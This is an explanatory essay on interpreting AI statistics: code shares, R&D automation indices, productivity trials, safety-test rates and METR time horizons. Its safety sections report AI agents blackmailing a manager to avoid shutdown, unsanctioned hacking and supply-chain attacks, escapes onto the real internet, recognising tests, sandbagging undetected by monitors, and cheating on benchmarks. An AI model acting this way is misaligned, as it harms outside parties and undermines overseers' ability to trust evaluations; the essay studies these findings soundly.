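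Researchers outside the companies have found much lower shares in public code. A study in the journal Science estimated that AI writes about 29% of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. It found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period studied. That is probably an undercount, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace.

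| Share | What counts as AI's work | Out of what | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | code that AI generated and engineers approved | all new code at Google, unit not given | Google |
| Over 80% | lines attributed to Claude | lines merged to production at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 29% | Python functions identified as AI-written | American programmers' functions on GitHub | outside researchers |
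| 17% | pull requests with traces of AI | pull requests in open-source AI projects | outside researchers |

The lower figures show that the companies' own figures are a poor guide to programming in general. Both sets could still be accurate, since programmers at AI companies probably use AI more than others do.

### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI has no involvement, to level 5, where AI works without any human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the levels that matter most here. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

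In August 2026, 26% of the measured work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Humans still supervise the work at level 4, and Claude also does a large part of the work at level 3. A headline that Claude "does a quarter of Anthropic's research" would leave out both facts.

Anthropic collected about 15,000 model R&D tasks from July's internal records, Slack messages and other documents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It organised them into 542 groups at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. It then used Claude to investigate how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model to assign the automation levels.

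The denominator is therefore a list of tasks, and a share of tasks can differ greatly from a share of working time. If Claude leads nine short tasks and a researcher spends a month on the tenth, Claude leads 90% of the tasks but very little of the working time. AI can also lengthen the list. Anthropic reports that in April Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Staff would probably never have done that work by hand, so it raises Claude's share without replacing anyone's labour.

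The index can also rise sharply when the work changes only a little. Suppose Claude did 80% of every task in February and 90% in August, and the grader counts 85% or more as level 4. The share of tasks that Claude "leads" would jump from zero to 100%. The real rise is surely less artificial, but so much work is already at level 3 that modest improvements could move many tasks to level 4.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Another Anthropic experiment shows how much the result of such an evaluation depends on which cases are chosen. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked Claude models to suggest a better next step. A Claude judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's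 choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had already made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both results, but the 64% figure alone would make the models seem better than the researchers.

Even with these faults, the index could be useful if Anthropic repeats it with the same tasks and grader, because a constant bias would distort the trend less than the level. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures, and those evaluators could rate a random sample of the tasks themselves.

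### From a share to a speed-up

Suppose a project takes one unit of time and AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster. That part now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

> speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If writing code takes 30% of the time and AI makes it five times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.06), or about 1.3. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, the overall speed-up would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

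| Share of original time, f | Speed-up if s = 5 | Speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 10 |

Using Anthropic's 80% as f in the formula would be a mistake, because f is a share of working time before AI, and the 80% is a share of lines of code after AI had increased their number. An engineer who used to spend 30% of her time writing code has f = 0.3 even if Claude now writes every line.

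The formula also assumes that AI creates no extra work. If checking the AI's output adds a fraction r of the original time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/s + r). In the example with f = 0.3 and s = 5, checking that adds 10% of the original time reduces the speed-up from 1.3 to about 1.16. At 24% the gain disappears, and beyond that AI slows the project down. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck in its work.

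### Trials and field studies

The best-known experiment on real programming work found that AI slowed developers down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published it in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from large projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

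The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They spent less time writing code when they used AI, but they spent time instructing it, waiting for it and checking what it produced.

The trial is strong evidence that people can misjudge how AI affects their own speed, even right after doing the work. But it is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far better, or about programmers new to a project, who have more to gain from help.

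METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. This time, many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger and decided to change the design.

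A company's records avoid that problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they make it harder to tell cause from effect. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and accounted for other trends at the company by comparing with colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

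Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with experience. By the tenth month, the company's output had roughly doubled. With stricter controls for changes over calendar time, the estimate was 1.5 times the old output. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output but not about the exact amount. They also regard the result as closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit its use.

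Pull requests were the company's official target, which gives developers a reason to produce more of them. He and colleagues checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces and found that the new pull requests were larger. Developers also didn't have to reverse or repair their changes more often. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and more of the human reviews were approvals without comment. A count of merged pull requests reflects the faster writing but doesn't show that review became less thorough.

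The public projects in *Comprehension Audits* provide less clear evidence that AI-written code gets less review. People reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The raw difference may therefore come from who uses AI, and a few busy contributors may have a large effect on it.

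Pull requests are only a step towards usable software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise correspondingly. The gap between coding and releases may arise because coding is only part of the work behind a release. By the speed-up formula, if coding were 36% of that work, making it 2.8 times faster would increase releases by about 30%. Developers may also be writing code that they never release. Either way, using coding activity to measure useful software would greatly overestimate the gain.

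### Anthropic's pace of progress

In September 2026, the month it published the 26% index, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI progress. The two findings are compatible because the index counts tasks that Claude leads, while acceleration is about how quickly each new model improves on the last. If the tasks Claude leads originally made up 26% of working time and now took no time, work would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

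Work at level 3 adds to this. Suppose Claude makes 26% of the work five times faster and another 64% one and a half times faster, and doesn't help with the remaining 10%. The work as a whole then goes about 1.7 times faster. These speeds are invented, but the example shows that AI can take part in 90% of the work without doubling the overall pace.

Newer evidence puts the acceleration closer to twofold. From August to October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving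 its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's. Its September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and a later report on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR also concluded that a public risk report from August had understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

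The September finding is therefore a poor guide to October, though METR's range is too wide to show that the pace has doubled. The pace matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Based on her reading of the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models, had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the contributions simply add up, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

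Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, users of the best internal model were estimating a gain of around twelve times in informal polls. METR called these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them, and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. METR's 2025 trial is another reason for caution.

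But even if staff really do their own work twelve times faster, the overall pace might only double. This would happen if that work originally took 55% of the time and the rest went on things like waiting for training runs, which got no faster.

METR's estimate may be too high, because the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and because progress in the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow. Further automation could also make the estimate too low. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help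 other companies speed up. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access.

### Counting discoveries

Companies also count their models' discoveries. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

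A correct Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem follows from its assumptions, and checking it doesn't require trusting OpenAI. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. They also have to judge whether the result is new and important, which Lean can't do. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. If it is correct and new, it could matter more than hundreds of routine results, but it counts as only one in the total. A more useful figure than 722 would be the number of manuscripts that independent specialists have checked and accepted as new.

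For the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026, the dispute is about credit. Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover it, as Reuters reported. But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

Both accounts could be true, since "helped discover" covers anything from suggesting the central idea to refining an analysis. Comparing the group's notes from before it used Claude with the full conversations would show what Claude added. Researchers could also give the same model only the published research and see whether it finds the enzyme system without the group's unpublished results.

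## Rates from safety tests and experiments

Safety researchers put AI models in situations where they could do harm, run each situation many times and count how often the models do it. The resulting percentage holds only for the situation the researchers built, so it shouldn't be read as the failure rate of a product. Similarly, a carmaker that crashes cars into a wall at 60 km/h learns what such a crash does to passengers, but not how often drivers hit walls.

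The most famous of these percentages comes from "Agentic Misalignment", a 2025 Anthropic study. Models worked as email agents with access to a company's confidential messages. In one scenario, the messages showed that a manager was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The Decoder reported that in a text-only version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the manager 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time.

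The 96% blackmail rate comes from a test set in one invented office, where the model had both a motive for blackmail and the means. A campaigner who told voters that AI models "blackmail people 96% of the time" would be applying that figure to models' behavior in general, which nobody has measured.

### From a test rate to a real-world rate

Let c be the share of all uses that put a model in the tested situation, t the rate of misbehaviour in that situation, and u the rate in all other uses. Then

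> real-world rate = c × t + (1 − c) × u

The blackmail test measures only how often the model resorts to blackmail in the tested situation. Suppose that rate is 96% and the model never blackmails anyone in other situations. If the tested situation comes up once in a million uses, it leads to about one case of blackmail per million uses. If it comes up once in a hundred uses, it leads to about 9,600 cases per million. Nobody knows how often it comes up, and the model may also misbehave in situations that no researcher has thought of. The real-world rate could therefore be far below the test rate, but it could also be above it when a test finds little misbehavior.

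A model's rate on the same test can change a lot with one change to the set-up. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, testers gave several models office tasks with ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% when the testers added OpenAI's standard policy on when to ask the user for approval. Users get that policy by default, so 7.4% is closer to their situation, though the testers had designed the tasks to provoke mistakes.

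### Two tests by the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm.

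Dividing the 19 unsanctioned actions by the 122 runs gives 16%, which is meaningless as a failure rate because several actions came from the same run. The share of runs with an unsanctioned action is 8%, but that averages over models with very different rates. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

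The ten runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used public instructions and accounts that one agent had left behind. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. A confidence interval for the 8% would assume independent runs, so it would overstate the precision of the evidence. AISI claims only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and makes no claim about how likely it is elsewhere.

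AISI next tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people rely on. The test ran entirely in a simulation, again with the filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of those attacks.

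The article's headline doesn't mention that the attacks took place in a simulation, although its text does. AISI's own headline, "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", includes this and is shorter. The phrase "despite being told not to" also needs care, because the 29.2% apparently comes from tests with less explicit instructions. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks "occasionally", according to Help Net Security, which gives no percentage for that version.

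OpenAI's tests rank the same two models the other way round:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed a supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacked a forbidden target planted in very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get round a warning or barrier in office tasks | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: serious warning flags in simulated coding work | 1.3 per 1,000 tasks | 0.6 per 1,000 tasks |

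The last row comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks of the kind OpenAI's own staff give to agents. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. Sol's rate in the simulation is about 1/400 of its rate in the planted-target test. The two tests measure different behaviour, so one rate can't be converted into the other, but the gap shows how much a rate depends on whether testers pick ordinary tasks or the hardest ones they can find. OpenAI warns that even the coding simulation isn't a direct measure of safety outside the company.

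Despite these differences, OpenAI's public safety overview concludes from the company's own evaluations that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than Sol "overall". OpenAI makes a mistake similar to the campaigner's here, because "overall" generalises from a handful of constructed scenarios to the model's behaviour as a whole. AISI's result, published weeks later, is a counterexample. The system card is more careful. Six days after its release, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

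### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Critics object that testers can get almost any behaviour if they remove the safeguards and block the honest ways to succeed. They can cite AISI's July exercise, in which a faulty prompt led the agent, in a number of runs, to believe wrongly that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. OpenAI points out that the prompt named some systems as off limits, but nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet. In his blog post *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) writes that the institute "accidentally attacked other companies" during a test with the filters off.

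Testers reply that they want to find out whether a behaviour is possible. One clear case, even in odd circumstances, refutes the claim that a model would never deceive a stranger to finish a task. Testers disable the filters to see what the model does without them, since filters can fail or be missing. AISI also found that some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts don't explain every case.

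The objection is a good reason not to use the rate as a forecast, but it doesn't refute the finding that the behaviour can occur. It is also weaker when the contrived conditions arise by accident, as they did at Anthropic.

Tests of ability have the same problem as tests of behaviour. In December 2026 AISI reported that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI noted that a bigger budget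 or a human guiding the agent could improve the models' results, so the test may understate what a determined attacker could do.

### Incidents without a denominator

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Help Net Security reports that the Australian prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

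Unlike simulations, these cases involved systems that belonged to real people. In one of Anthropic's cases, 15 outside computers installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. The cases also show that earlier reassurance was misplaced, since Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this severe.

A rate also needs a denominator, the number of occasions on which the same thing could have happened. Anthropic has come closest to supplying one. It first searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of records, which turned out to contain a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million internal records, of which 9.2 million showed signs of internet access, and found no others as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs. If we count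 each run as one record, the figures allow three very different rates:

| Denominator | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 records from the first search | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9.2 million records with signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 481 million records in the wider scan | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

A critic could cite the top row and a company the bottom one. The bottom row is the least informative, because most of those records showed no sign that the model could have reached anybody outside. Even the top row is too broad. All four incidents happened in tests by one outside partner that had left the internet connected by mistake, so the relevant number is how many of that partner's runs had the fault.

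None of these rates applies to customers. The records are internal, and the hacking tests ran without the safeguards that come with the released models. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a count. Measuring the rate for customers would require counting how often their agents had both internet access and a task they couldn't finish honestly, and reliably detecting when something went wrong.

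Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation to study the behaviour more closely. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The drop is encouraging, but the percentages are again values of t. Anthropic thinks they are probably higher than a fixed scenario would give, because an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in use.

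### When a test finds nothing

A result of zero is easy to mistake for proof of safety. If a behaviour has a true rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 runs, its rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 events in a million uses. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

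The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But even very low rates matter to a company whose model is used a million times a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses would happen about ten times a day, yet a test of 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of missing it. To rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, testers would need three million runs in which the behaviour never occurred.

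The rule also applies to comparing GPT-5.5 with Sol. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs in AISI's simulation, but 48 per model would fit both percentages, with 14 attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, its true rate could still be about 6%, the same as Sol's observed rate, even though it never attacked. The test would then be good evidence that Astra attacks more often than Sol in this scenario, but poor evidence that Sol attacks more often than GPT-5.5. In the July exercise, the five models with clean records had only about nine runs each. The rule is a rough approximation for so few runs, but even by the exact formula, the true rate could be as high as 28%.

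All this assumes that the runs are a fair sample of the uses people care about. OpenAI's zero for Astra in the planted-target test came from two planted services in unusually hard hacking tasks. More runs of the same tasks would lower the upper bound on the rate for those tasks but would not show whether Astra respects limits when it handles somebody's email.

### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is even weaker evidence if the model recognized that it was being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues warn that this could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

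The rule of three shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs but recognises 900 of them as tests. Only the other 100 show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, so the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all 1,000, the runs set no upper limit. Testers rarely know how many runs a model recognised, because it doesn't always write down everything that influences its behaviour.

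A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to do this, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. That doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted, but it makes a low score on a test of a dangerous skill less reassuring.

Recognizing a test can also weaken an alarming result, since a model may do harm because it thinks nobody real will suffer. In Anthropic's rebuilt scenario, which was entirely simulated, the model believed at least part of the situation was fake in every run with severe harm.

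This is less reassuring given the original incident, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that too readily concludes it is in a test can do real damage, so that mistake does little to excuse its behaviour.

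### The biology trial

Experiments with people can avoid some of these problems because researchers can measure uplift, the difference between what users achieve with AI and without it. Models score well on biology benchmarks, often better than experts, which has raised fears that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models with such scores also help beginners with laboratory work.

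Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether they completed the three core tasks.

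Four of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rate was so low that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if AI doubled the odds of success.

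They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that completion rates were low. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range, which runs from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is slightly lower, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

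Someone playing down the risk could write that beginners with AI did slightly worse than those without it, while someone raising the alarm could write that AI makes beginners 42% more likely to succeed, or "up to 2.6 times". Each version uses a number from the trial but leaves out the uncertainty. The first presents a difference of one person as a finding, and the "up to" version presents the upper end of an interval as the result.

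The other evidence favours a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI rated its help lower, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

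The trial is fairly good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Even at the top of the interval for the main outcome, about 17% of the AI group would have finished, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The trial doesn't show whether AI helps trained biologists more, and newer models may help beginners more. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks, so their success rates don't show how many people could carry out a whole project on their own. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

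## Projections to systems that do not yet exist

Researchers could test the AI models of mid-2025 with beginners in a laboratory, but they can't yet test the models of 2030. Claims about those future models have to rest on a trend in past measurements, a causal model of progress, or an analogy with something we understand better. They also assume that what held for past systems will hold for new ones.

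The weakest assumption in extrapolating a trend is that the trend will continue. For example, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extrapolates the leading AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits there is something silly about this extrapolation, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but still gives it some weight because AI could in principle do everything.

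A causal model can allow for a slowdown, but someone has to choose its input values. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the values in its model come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The best-known analogy used in these projections is with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers' speed with the brain's and predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a brain, and gave a median date of 2050. Both forecasts assume that a machine needs roughly as much computation as a brain does, which nobody can check before such a machine exists.

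### How METR computes a time horizon

Many recent forecasts start from a trend that METR measures. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, proposed the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. They estimated the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 4 hours and another 16, the task counts as 8 hours long (√(4 × 16)). An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With task length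 on a logarithmic scale, we can write it as

> p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The fit chooses h and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

> t₈₀ = h × 2^(−ln 4 / β)

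Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, a value made up for this example. The 80% horizon is then 2.4 hours. The model would succeed on about 90% of one-hour tasks and 35% of 24-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can hand the model 12 hours of work and rely on the result, or that the model has an even chance of solving each 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

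The horizon also differs from the time an agent spends working, because agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR pays are new to each task, so an "eight-hour task" is closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an employee who knows the code. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, but agents do worse on messier work, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

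### Choices that move the horizon

Changing the test tasks changes the measured time horizon of the same models. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Lower horizons for old models and higher ones for new models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR considers the new suite better but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of task difficulty.

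Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those. It estimated the times for the other 26, so its measurements are least reliable for the newest models, whose results depend most on long tasks. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also points out that a model can improve at some tasks and get a lower horizon. This can happen because better results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, which may shift its 50% point towards shorter tasks.

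The treatment of cheating made the largest difference of all. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Runs with cheating count as | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
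|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing, because METR drops them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released months earlier. If cheating counts as success, Sol's time horizon is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Dropping the runs that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

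METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants tasks done within the rules, but it understates Sol's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks without breaking them. METR considers none of the three figures robust. They range from 11.3 to 270 hours, or about 4.6 doublings, so the choice of scoring rule alone can change the estimate as much as 13 months of progress at the fastest rate METR has measured, or two and a half years at the slowest.

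### A projection from 12 hours

METR reports different doubling times depending on which years it includes in the fit. The table extends each from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, about the level of Claude Opus 4.6:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | February 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours | 159 hours |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours | 571 hours |
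| since 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours | 3,530 hours |

The formula is 12 × 2^(d/D) hours, where d is the number of days since February 2026 and D is the doubling time in days. A doubling time of 196 days gives about 1.9 doublings a year, while one of 89 days gives about 4.1. After two years, the slower trend reaches about a month of full-time work and the faster one reaches well over a year and a half.

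All three rows use the same measurements of recent models. Starting the fit in 2019 averages the recent growth with slower early years, while starting it in 2024 means assuming that the early years no longer matter. METR's confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from choosing a start year. For the fit since 2023, the interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives 58 to 128 hours in February 2027. The other two rows' projections, 44 and 206 hours, are both outside that range.

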